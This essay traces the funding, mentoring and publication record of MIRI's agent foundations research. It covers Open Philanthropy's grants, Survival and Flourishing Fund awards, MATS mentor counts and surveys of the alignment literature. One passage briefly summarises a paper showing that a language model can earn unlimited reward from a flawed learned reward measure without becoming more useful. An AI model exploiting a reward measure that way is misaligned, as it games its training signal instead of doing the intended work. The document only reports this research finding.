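### What outside funders thought of the work

Open Philanthropy had doubts about agent foundations from the start. Before making its first grant in 2016, it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from the agent foundations agenda. Four were about logical uncertainty and one about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. The reviewers included eight outside academics and four technical advisers, among them Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to AI safety.

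Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It compared the five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, although one reviewer thought few computer scientists could do the work in one paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI's leaders later applied a similar deadline argument to the same work.

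The review limited MIRI's growth because Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. The larger grant would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy still made a grant partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment, and partly because it valued having people in the field who thought so differently from everyone else. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time the review had taken.

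MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, their reaction is weak evidence about the quality of the work. *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, by a donor who partly agreed with the review, still called its assessment of MIRI's progress "quite unfair". But the fundraising problem is the same whether or not the review was fair, because a funder who cannot recognise good work has little reason to pay for more of it.

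Open Philanthropy became more generous a year later because of the fifth result, logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Outside reviewers had not seen this result in 2016 because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field gave it a very positive review, and Open Philanthropy then awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It remained sceptical overall because of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had funded several other groups by then.

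By October 2017, when this money was awarded, MIRI had already made the 2017 directions its main effort. A success in agent foundations had helped raise money that MIRI was free to spend on a different programme.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another $2.65 million over two years, and the $7.7 million followed in 2020. Both times, the funder wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy was giving nearly $4 million a year under the 2020 grant alone, up from $500,000 in 2016, although its published assessments showed little increase in its confidence in the research. The size of the grants was therefore a misleading measure of its confidence in agent foundations.

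### Raising money without an employer

After June 2024 the researchers had to persuade funders themselves. A little over a month after losing his job, Abram Demski wrote that he had not yet secured any funding. MIRI's decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs had taken up more. He opened a Patreon page, though he did not expect it to become his main income. He liked the idea of being paid by people who already valued his work instead of having to keep justifying it in grant applications. One reader soon signed up for the $500-a-month tier, and another told him to add a $10,000-a-month tier in case someone wanted it.

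MIRI's tax filing for 2024 lists "other" compensation of $132,111 for Demski and $222,834 for Garrabrant, several times the usual amount for its research staff. These sums probably include severance pay, which would have given both some time to look for grants before they needed other work.

Supporters of the former team set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of its members. In the fund's process, a group of evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn then decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software combines their estimates into proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes these awards for work on the theory of agency:

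| Recipient | Amount recommended |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,667,000** |

The total, $1.67 million, is about 5% of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended in that round. MIRI received almost as much, $1.6 million, mostly as a pledge to match other donations. Only part of the $1.67 million went to agent foundations in the narrow sense. Sam Eisenstat and James Payor had worked at MIRI, and AFFINE had applied on behalf of others who had. Those awards, which could be counted as funding for MIRI's agenda, total about $1.04 million, or 3% of the round.

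That would pay for five researchers at Garrabrant's 2023 rate, so the agenda's funding may not have fallen much in absolute terms by 2025, but it was much less secure. More than half of it went to Eisenstat's programme, and all of it depended on one donor. MIRI could run for two years or more on its reserves, but an independent researcher may have to stop within months if an application fails. Income is therefore a useful early signal for these researchers, which it never was at MIRI.

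Soares and Malo Bourgon were among the fund's twelve evaluators in 2025, so two of MIRI's leaders again had some influence over funding for this research. The fund publishes only combined figures for each group of evaluators. The group of six that included Soares and Bourgon accounted for $251,000 of Eisenstat's award and $43,000 of AFFINE's two awards. The fund also named MIRI as the charity to receive half of Eisenstat's money. MIRI was apparently willing to handle restricted funds for one researcher a year after refusing to do so for the whole team.

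AFFINE's budget remained small. In 2026 it asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors can fund individual projects, to prepare its second alignment seminar. According to Manifund's *AFFINE Event-Prep*, the core team planned to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. Manifund lists one donation of $10,000. The organisers think incentives in AI safety are "heavily tilted" against open-ended research whose value is hard to see from outside. They wrote this while asking for money, but Open Philanthropy's difficulties in 2016 support at least part of their complaint.

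### Money for alignment theory in 2025 and 2026

Far more money is now available for alignment theory in general. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

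More than 800 applicants competed in the first round, and 60 won grants. The institute judged proposals partly on whether they were feasible and "actionable", and helped shortlisted applicants work out how their research would make a difference. It is hard to explain how work on a problem like tiling would make a difference while researchers are still looking for the right assumptions.

The institute's priorities include a lot of theory. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory, cryptography and computational complexity first, then economics, game theory, probability and learning theory. Agent foundations is not among the headings, though some of it could fit under them. For example, infra-Bayesianism is a form of learning theory, and decision theory has much in common with game theory.

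The three winning projects described in UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* are some distance from MIRI's agenda:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker is trained to have as little agency as possible.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour.
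- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

The first relates to agent foundations in the broad sense, since it concerns how to limit agency. None of them addresses how an agent can trust its successor.

A second funding round was due to open in summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

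The largest recent grant went to a related kind of theory. In August 2023, four people who distribute money through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which uses mathematics to study how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calls this Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, and it is three times MIRI's total spending from 2010 to 2024. A funder who expects advanced AI soon has an obvious reason to prefer Timaeus, because it studies the networks that developers actually train, whereas most of MIRI's agenda concerns idealised agents.

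The identifiable grants to MIRI's agenda in 2025 and 2026 come to roughly $1 million, nearly all of it from Tallinn. That is less than 1% of the Timaeus grant alone. Other Alignment Project awards may add to the $1 million. The agenda's share of the money for alignment theory is now tiny, mainly because the total has grown so much. The amount it receives may still be close to what the team cost MIRI in its last years.

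## Mentors and trainees in the MATS programme

Most of the grant money for agent foundations in 2025 went to people who already knew the subject, several of whom had worked at MIRI. Such grants sustain a field only while its members stay. Newcomers have to replace those who leave, and they have trouble learning agent foundations from papers alone. Researchers who publish a theorem state the assumptions they settled on but seldom explain why they rejected others, and choosing assumptions is much of the work. Someone who studies neural networks can test a hunch on a small network the same afternoon. In agent foundations, the nearest substitute for such a test is talking to an experienced researcher who remembers which definitions failed.

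Many newcomers to AI safety meet mentors through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme based mainly in Berkeley that began in late 2021. Trainees usually spend about ten weeks in a "stream", a set of places offered by one mentor or group and organised around a research agenda. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, MATS described one-to-one work with a mentor as the quickest way to learn alignment theory, and said that a reading list alone was worse for many people. It thought mentors' time was the main limit on the programme and hoped that trainees would become mentors.

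Paul Rapoport had a doctorate in geometric group theory and had finished a postdoc before he joined the summer 2024 programme, according to MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. His mentor was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had joined MIRI full time in 2017. Rapoport worked on natural latents, a theory of when different agents will use the same concepts to describe the world. In March 2025 he co-authored *Understanding Trust* with Demski.

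A small subject does not need many mentors. Suppose *N* people work in it and a fraction *d* of them leave each year. There are *M* mentors, each of whom takes *k* trainees a year, and a fraction *s* of the trainees stay in the subject. The number of researchers holds steady when

*M* × *k* × *s* = *N* × *d*

If a field has ten researchers and one leaves each year, a single mentor can replace the loss by taking three trainees a year, one of whom stays. If that mentor stops and nobody takes over, a yearly loss of one in ten leaves about six researchers after five years and three or four after ten. These figures are invented, and people can enter a field without a formal programme, as the founders of agent foundations did. But the example shows why losing the only mentor matters much more than losing one of four.

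### How many mentors work on agent foundations?

MATS has published the names of most of its mentors, so a rough count is possible. The strict count below includes mentors whose main subject was agent foundations, regardless of their employer. The broad count uses a category that MATS called "agency" when it chose mentors for winter 2024–25. This category includes agent foundations, cooperative AI (how AI systems can avoid conflict with one another), value learning (how a system can infer what people want) and shard theory (which explains an agent's values as a collection of influences built up in training). Some of that work is experimental, so the broad count includes people whom few would call agent foundations researchers.

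| Programme and kind of list | Mentors | Strict count | Added by the broad definition | Strict share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022, announced | 6 | Wentworth | Armstrong | 17% | 33% |
| Winter 2022–23, announced | 17 | Hebbar, Kosoy, Soares, Wentworth | Armstrong, Clifton, Critch, Gorman, Pope, Turner | 24% | 59% |
| Summer 2023, final | 15 | Hebbar, Wentworth | Clifton, Turner | 13% | 27% |
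| Winter 2023–24, final | 23 | Kosoy | Clifton, Oesterheld | 4% | 13% |
| Summer 2024, announced | 24 | none | Carroll, DiGiovanni, Schroeder de Witt | 0% | 13% |
| Summer 2024, with known additions | about 40 | Benson-Tilsen, Sahil | the three above, Franklin, Libkind, Moreira Tomei | at least 5% | at least 20% |
| Winter 2024–25, accepted | 38 | no names | six in all | unknown | 16% |
| Summer 2025 | no names | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
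| Winter 2026, confirmed by July 2025 | 46 | none | Carroll | 0% | 2% |
| Summer 2026, some streams only | 100 | Demski | unknown | at least 1% | at least 1% |
| Autumn 2026, theory track only | 8 streams | Demski | two streams | not comparable | not comparable |

By the strict count, the number of agent foundations mentors peaked at four in the list of 17 mentors that MATS announced for winter 2022–23, and has since fallen to about one. It has not fallen since summer 2022, as the lists for that summer and summer 2026 each contain one. The share of mentors working on agent foundations has fallen from both starting points, mainly because the programme grew from six mentors to 100.

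Two borderline cases affect the decline from the peak. Vivek Hebbar's research at MIRI combined agent foundations with experiments. Without him, the first four strict counts are one, three, one and one. Caspar Oesterheld works on decision theory, one of the original problems of agent foundations, but the table puts him under the broad definition because he also works on cooperation between AI systems. Counting him under the strict definition would raise the winter 2023–24 count from one to two.

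With numbers this small, chance could have produced much of the difference. The lists for winter 2022–23 and winter 2023–24 have 40 places in total, five of them filled by strict cases. If those five were distributed at random, at least four would be in the earlier list about 9% of the time. Counting Oesterheld as a sixth case raises the figure to 20%. Mentors are not chosen at random, so this check is rough, but it is a reason not to read much into any one pair of lists.

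The broad count also depends on a few decisions about whom to include. Alex Turner helped develop shard theory, but the table leaves him out after summer 2023 because his trainees the next winter worked on confining a neural network's abilities to chosen parts of it. Michael Dennis and Oliver Richardson, both on the winter 2026 list, have done theoretical work that could qualify them, which would raise that list's broad count from one to three.

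### Announced mentors, final mentors and places

Some of the lists date from before the programme began, and they changed. MATS announced 22 mentors for winter 2023–24. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives a final list of 23, which omits three of those mentors and adds four others. Its opening gives the total as 20, so even a final count can be uncertain.

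The early mentor list for summer 2024 was misleading. In May, MATS listed 24 mentors in six tracks, none of whom worked mainly on agent foundations. By the time the programme ran there were about 40, including Benson-Tilsen. According to MATS's *Matthew Farr*, they also included Sahil, formerly of MIRI, who mentored with Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute. A reader of the May list would have concluded that agent foundations had disappeared from MATS in the same summer that MIRI's team left. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* gives only a partial list of mentors for winter 2026, so the absence of strict cases from it deserves the same caution.

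The number of trainees matters more for the future of a subject than the number of mentors. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside), made this point in the discussion of the winter 2023–24 retrospective. He had taken ten trainees himself that winter. Winter 2024–25 is the only programme with full figures by track. Its agency mentors had 16% of the mentor places but 13% of the trainees, ten out of 77.

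Comparing mentor shares across years is even less reliable because each mentor now has fewer trainees. MATS's *Winter 2023* gives 58 trainees and 17 mentors for winter 2022–23, or 3.4 trainees per mentor. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 trainees and 100 mentors, or 1.2 trainees per mentor. One reason is a "megastream" in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and some supervise trainees jointly. Each of these mentors lowers Demski's share of the list but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of places for trainees who want to study trust between agents.

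### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS picks mentors first and lets them choose their trainees, so its judgement of a research agenda determines whether newcomers can study it there. For winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues list six considerations:

- how much the agenda is likely to reduce catastrophic risk from AI;
- what trusted experts think of the person and the agenda;
- the agenda's "exploration value", including whether it could bring about a change of paradigm if the field needed one;
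- the person's experience in research and mentoring;
- what the person would do without MATS's support;
- how the choice would affect ideas and talent in the wider field.

The first consideration counts against agent foundations if the deadline argument is right, but exploration value favours agent foundations. MATS also recognised that a mentor's value depends on who else is in the programme. The first agent foundations mentor may add more than an eighth interpretability mentor, even if each of the eight looks better when judged alone. MATS knew that its choices could shape the field, since it had about 60 trainees when the field had about 500 technical researchers.

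Funders affect the result indirectly, because the number of trainees MATS can take depends on its funding, which depends partly on how much funders like the mentors. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, wrote after the summer 2023 programme that funders' preferences partly determined the choice of mentors. He largely agreed with those preferences, but wanted a wider range of donors so that MATS could make more speculative bets. Open Philanthropy, which had doubted MIRI's agenda since 2016, was among MATS's donors in 2024. There is no sign that it asked MATS to avoid agent foundations, but a programme may avoid a field without being asked if it expects a donor to be unenthusiastic about it.

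For winter 2024–25, MATS had 87 applications from prospective mentors, which 12 advisers rated from 1 to 10. It generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. One adviser worked on agent foundations and six on interpretability. Nearly every application had at least three reviewers, so most of an agent foundations applicant's ratings probably came from people in other areas. If the specialist gave a 9 and two others gave a 5 and a 6, the average would be 6.7, below the usual cutoff. MATS partly corrected for this by paying special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas.

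The results do not suggest a strong bias against theory at this stage:

| Track | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

Agency applicants did slightly worse than the overall rate of 44% but better than interpretability applicants. MATS did not divide the agency track further, so agent foundations applicants could still have done badly within it. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors, and the programme's new advisers included Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who both work on the theory of cooperation.

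Rejection explains even less of the earlier fall. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, and a year later it turned down only about two of the people who expressed interest. By then the strict count had already fallen from four to two, probably because Soares and Kosoy did not offer to mentor that summer. For winter 2026 the acceptance rate was 27%, so rejection could have kept out several agent foundations mentors. The rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it did, because it fell as more people applied from every part of the field.

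### What has the change done to trainees?

Late in 2025, a critic argued to Kidd that the median MATS trainee had become worse over several programmes, and that half could not explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standards with each programme, and that trainees' coding test scores, mentor ratings and job placements had all improved. The acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

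Kidd suggested that the critic was noticing "an increasing pivot from more theoretical to empirical AI safety mentors". He thought it was good that the average trainee now spent more time on machine learning experiments and less on reading about strategy. The critic answered that ratings could rise simply because more mentors wanted machine learning skill and MATS had become better at finding it. The critic was not reassured by a lower acceptance rate either, because a prestigious programme also attracts more people who want the prestige.

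Both can be right, because they disagree about which skills trainees need. The coding test that MATS introduced in winter 2023–24 measures general programming ability, which is useful for experiments on language models but nearly irrelevant to a proof about trust. A programme can therefore improve by every measure Kidd cited yet become a worse source of agent foundations researchers.

Kidd also thought that the proportion of strong "Connectors" at MATS had probably fallen but that their number had generally risen, though he gave no figures. He attributed the rise to the programme's growth and to MATS deliberately choosing mentors from different areas. MATS uses "Connectors" for people who connect theory with experiments and open up new lines of work, and "Iterators" for people who are good at developing and testing existing ideas. If Kidd was right, strong Connectors could make up a smaller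 share of the people the critic met at a MATS event, even though the programme had more of them.

### MIRI's recruits

MIRI used to run its own programmes to introduce newcomers to its research. From 2015 it held summer fellowships, and later workshops for computer scientists, with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. By 2022 it was also taking people from MATS. In the discussion of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Kidd named five former trainees who did what he called "empirical agent foundations" at MIRI: Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen, Peter Barnett, James Lucassen and Thomas Kwa. According to MATS, another alumnus continued his MATS research at MIRI before leaving to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

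For a short time this arrangement could have sustained itself, because MATS trained researchers, MIRI employed them, and Hebbar later mentored in two MATS programmes. But Kidd mentioned the five because their research had not continued at MIRI. He wrote this before the summer 2024 programme began, when MIRI's agent foundations team still existed, so the new recruits had left while the longer-serving team remained.

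Some of them soon turned to other subjects. Barnett moved to technical governance at MIRI. Kwa continued to prove theorems, but about systems that people train and use. He is an author of two papers in MATS's *Winter 2024*, which covers the winter 2023–24 programme. The first concerns a common way of training language models, in which the model is rewarded according to a learned measure of quality and penalised for straying from its original behaviour. Kwa and his co-authors proved that if the measure's errors are sometimes extremely large, a model can earn unlimited reward without becoming more useful than it was at the start. The second paper proves lower bounds on the accuracy of a small neural network. Hebbar is an author of a third paper, on removing harmful behaviour from language models.

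MIRI's mentoring also changed subject, which a count of its mentors would not show. Soares was a mentor in winter 2022–23, when agent foundations peaked in the programme. In summer 2024, MIRI's mentor was Lisa Thiergart, herself a former MATS trainee. MATS's *David Abecassis* describes one project she supervised, which forecast relations between the United States and China as AI becomes more powerful.

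### Do newcomers drift to easier problems?

John Wentworth, a mentor in three of the early programmes, offered an explanation for such moves in December 2024. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* compared the field to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because it is too dark to search where they fell. He argued that newcomers try the hard problems, make no progress and turn to something more tractable. Those who remain have mostly found an easier problem, although nobody has shown that solving it would make powerful AI safe. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with more technical skill, at about the level of a physics postdoc, because they would have a better chance of making progress on the hard problems.

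Trainees have reasons to prefer quick results. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of them considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment, and funding worried them more than it had at the start. One trainee that winter, Ali Cataltepe, wrote a theoretical paper with Kosoy on how much computation is needed to run certain systems built from simple parts. By August 2026 it had three citations, while a paper from the same programme on language models that favour their own writing had 449. Several of the experimental papers had as few citations as Cataltepe's, but the highly cited ones were about language models.

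However, one commenter on the winter 2023–24 retrospective argued that trainees' interests reflect how MATS selects mentors and trainees. Only one of that winter's 23 mentors worked on agent foundations in the strict sense, so most trainees never had the chance to try it and then drift away. If the commenter is right, Wentworth's remedy would do little by itself, because a brilliant physicist who joins an interpretability stream will work on interpretability.

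The two explanations predict different outcomes for people who begin in an agent foundations stream. If Wentworth is right, many of them should leave for other topics even when they could continue. The MIRI recruits are the closest thing to a test, and several did leave, but their project had ended, so they may have had little choice.

MATS had already defended the move toward experiments when a reader of its summer 2023 report worried that it favoured projects with clear feedback over speculative and neglected ones. Kidd replied that projects that frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value. Someone who leaves an intractable problem may simply have learned that it is intractable, just as MIRI's leaders lost hope in their own programmes. Wentworth could reply that a problem can be intractable for most people and still necessary to solve. Data about trainees cannot settle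 the older disagreement over whether agent foundations is necessary.

### The theory track in 2026

MATS now has a separate theory track for problems that experiments on today's models may never settle. For autumn 2026, it looked for people with "serious mathematical maturity" who could work on a question before its correct formulation was clear. It listed mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory as good backgrounds, similar to those Wentworth had in mind. It also expected many trainees to continue refining their results after the ten-week programme.

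Agent foundations is a small part of this track. Of its eight streams, only Demski's has that label. Two more fit the broad definition: one is an attempt to develop a theory of intelligence that accounts for agents modelling, threatening and merging with each other, and the other includes work on acausal trade, in which agents cooperate without communicating because each can reason about what the other will do. The remaining five cover mathematical explanations of neural networks, simplified models of deep learning, the structure of what networks represent, proofs that an AI's output is correct, and the moral status of AI systems. According to MATS, an earlier version of the track, from May, had Demski's stream but neither of the other two, so the number of streams fitting the broad definition rose from one to three within months.

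Demski's stream continues his work on trust between agents, which he hopes will eventually produce practical advice for building AI systems. In a second, more speculative line of research, he tries to guess that advice in advance. MATS's *Abram Demski* lists two essential requirements: the ability to read and write proofs, and some fluency with probability and expected utility. It describes a trainee's suitability as "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Trainees need mathematical skill to produce and check proofs, and philosophical skill may help them see which theorems are worth proving. They settle on a topic with Demski by the second week. By default, each then meets him alone for an hour a week, and the whole group meets for another two hours.

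## Papers, forum posts and periods of silence

Outsiders can't see what a mentor and a trainee work out together until someone writes it up. Papers and forum posts are the most public evidence that a research agenda is active, and they are easy to count. Counts of agent foundations work exist from 2022 onward, but they are hard to compare because they measure different things.

### The largest cluster in 2022

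*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) mapped the field by analysing 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers have shared their work since 2018. A language model turned each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects had similar lists.

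Kirchner and colleagues then grouped the articles using k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres among the articles, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They chose five groups, a number they admit is partly subjective, and named each one by looking at its most prolific authors and typical articles.

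| Cluster | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork for alignment | 988 |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and getting AI to respect it | 670 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward | 567 |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 |

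Alignment foundations was the largest cluster, with about 31% of the articles. The share is approximate because the cluster counts add up to 3,201 articles, while the counts for the two sources add up to only 2,845. The cluster covers more than MIRI's agenda. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes it as "foundational work" and includes natural abstractions, which John Wentworth works on, and the use of causal models to study what a system has an incentive to do.

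Five people wrote up to 45% of the articles in the cluster, depending on how many they wrote jointly. Stuart Armstrong had 154, Scott Garrabrant 95, Abram Demski 94, Wentworth 57 and a pseudonymous author, Diffractor, 44. If Armstrong alone had stopped posting, the cluster could have shrunk by about 16%, which would look like a serious decline to anyone counting articles instead of people.

Kirchner and colleagues graph the cluster's yearly article count and share but do not give the numbers. They call the cluster the historical origin of alignment research, so its share must have been high at first and fallen as other subjects appeared. Its count probably still rose, because the whole field grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to over 400.

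The first version of the project's data showed a steep but false drop in arXiv papers after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. The team suspected a mistake because their main list of papers dated from early 2020 and they had added few newer ones by hand. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and used it to find the missing ones in arXiv's artificial intelligence section. With those included, the number of arXiv papers had risen about as fast as the number of forum posts.

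The forum posts run to March 2022, fifteen months after MIRI announced that the 2017 directions had largely failed. By then its leaders had stopped trying to expand the agent foundations team, but two of the team's members were among the three most prolific authors in the field's largest cluster. Researchers can evidently publish a lot while their sponsor is losing confidence.

### The shallow reviews

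A different kind of record begins with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, posted in November 2023. It lists research agendas instead of articles, and gives for each some names, recent outputs and a rough estimate of full-time staff. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) updated the list a year later, after about an hour's work on each entry. These are the entries closest to agent foundations:

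| Agenda | Staff, 2023 | Staff, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | 2 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth and others) | 2 | 1–10 |
| Agents made up of smaller agents | 4 | 1–10 |
| Causal models of agents | 4–8 | 1–10 |
| Theory of optimisation | no estimate | 1–10 |
| Theory of corrigibility (AI that accepts correction) | 3 | 1–10 |
| A fully mathematical goal for AI | 3 | 1–10 |
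| Boundaries between agents and their surroundings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Former MIRI recruits, including Hebbar | 2 | no theory entry |
| Alex Altair's group, later called Dovetail | no entry | 2 |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | no entry | "Graveyard" |

The 2023 estimates add up to between 21 and 25 people. The 2024 total could be anywhere from 11.5 to 65.5, because most entries switched from a single number to a range. Based on the two reviews, the number of people working on these agendas could have halved or nearly tripled. Among the agendas with a single figure in both years, one estimate rose by 1 and another fell by 0.5.

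The categories also changed. In 2023 the theory section included the company Conjecture's attempt to build AI that imitates human reasoning, with an estimated 11 staff. In 2024 that agenda was moved to a new section, "Safety by design", which reduced the theory count by 11 even though nobody had changed jobs. Shard theory stayed in the theory section, although the 2024 review describes it as "now more of an empirical ML agenda". Adding up selected entries is therefore better than adding up the whole section.

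MIRI's team still existed in November 2023 but has no entry in that year's main list of active agendas. It appears in the 2024 "Graveyard" of inactive agendas, with a note that some members continue to work on alignment elsewhere. Comparing the two years' lists of active agendas would not reveal that the team had closed, because it is on neither.

The earlier graveyard, in *Appendices to the live agendas*, already included "MIRI youngbloods", meaning Hebbar and other recent recruits. The main list published the same day counted their project as active, with about two people and a $269,200 grant to Hebbar. Both entries are defensible, since the recruits' work at MIRI had ended but some of it was continuing elsewhere. The same graveyard lists logical inductors, the subject of MIRI's most admired result. Researchers can stop publishing on a topic because they gave up on it or because they finished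 the main work, and a list of dead agendas doesn't show which.

The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), took about two hours per entry, twice as long as the second. If it lists more papers for an agenda than the second edition did, the extra searching may be the reason.

### Private, renamed and outgrown work

All these counts depend on what researchers make public. MIRI's results from the 2017 directions were "nondisclosed by default", meaning they stayed private unless someone decided to publish them. The 2023 review did not look for secret work. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a forum summary of the 2022 mapping project, warns that some important topics may leave no documents because researchers consider them too dangerous to publish.

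Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a programme has stopped, and then sees it publish nothing for a year. Let *a* be the probability of such a year if the programme has stopped, and *b* the probability if it is still running. The new probability that it has stopped is

0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

For a group that normally publishes, *a* might be 0.9 and *b* 0.1, and the probability rises to 69%. For a group that keeps its results private, *a* might be 0.95 and *b* 0.8, and the probability rises only to 23%. These inputs are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on their exact values, because silence is informative only about people who would otherwise have published.

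The rule hid agent foundations much less than it hid the 2017 directions, as the output of Garrabrant and Demski shows. Someone who judged MIRI by its publications in 2019 would therefore have seen mostly agent foundations and might have taken it for the institute's main work, although it was a secondary programme.

Renaming makes research harder to track even when everything is public. The 2023 graveyard lists debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, with the note that it "is now called Critiques". Agent foundations is especially easy to lose track of in this way because its problems overlap with those of neighbouring subjects. Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI's team, appears in the 2024 review under natural abstractions. The theory entries that year don't name Demski or Garrabrant, although Demski had announced in the summer that he would mainly continue his research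 on tiling. The review excludes exploratory research, "anything which doesn't have a manifesto", so it could miss a researcher who has just lost an employer and hasn't written one.

Counting posts by label can also overstate the amount of research. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page collects posts that users have filed under that name. It includes an April 2026 paper by Vanessa Kosoy on predicting sequences, so output in the broad sense continued well after MIRI's team had gone. But it also includes a 2020 post asking for critiques of the agenda, so anyone who counts every entry counts criticism as research.

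A share is also a problematic measure because it depends on other people's work. The 2023 review counted about 63 people testing what AI models can do, and the 2024 review counted over 100. Kosoy's agenda grew by half in the same period, from two people to three, but still shrank slightly relative to that group. The 2023 review introduces theory with the remark "This used to be all we could do." Part of theory's early dominance came from the lack of alternatives, since researchers had few real systems to test before powerful language models existed.

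### Twenty-one months without a newsletter

MIRI's newsletter stopped after July 2022 and resumed in April 2024. The gap looks like an ideal warning sign, because it began almost two years before the agent foundations team left and any subscriber could see it.

A subscriber in late 2023 could reasonably have inferred that regular reporting was a low priority for MIRI and that it had little it was eager to announce. Together with the earlier news about the 2017 directions, this suggested that MIRI was between plans, which it later confirmed.

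The newsletter covered all of MIRI, however, so the gap did not show whether agent foundations or another programme was in trouble. Subscribers could not tell whether the cause was a research problem, a staffing problem, or a decision that newsletters were not worth the effort. MIRI was still communicating publicly, and readers could learn far more from Yudkowsky's *TIME* article in March 2023 and the announcement of new leadership in October than from the missing newsletters.

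Anyone who took the newsletter's return as a sign of health would have been misled, because MIRI had turned to communications and policy by then. The next issue, MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), reported that its Technical Governance Team had sent comments to two American government agencies and the United Nations. The newsletter probably came back because MIRI was putting more effort into communications, and the same change of priorities left less room for the agent foundations team. The team's departure was announced two months after the newsletter resumed.

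### What secrecy cost the researchers

In the post announcing that he had lost his job, Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that he thought this slows it significantly. Some people at MIRI disagreed. He accepted that some work should stay private, chiefly work that could make AI more dangerous, but highly secretive work at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he found it hard to see how it could help. The idea had always been that if MIRI found something good enough, "something would happen", but he did not know what. He planned to write more in public and to open some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to listen.

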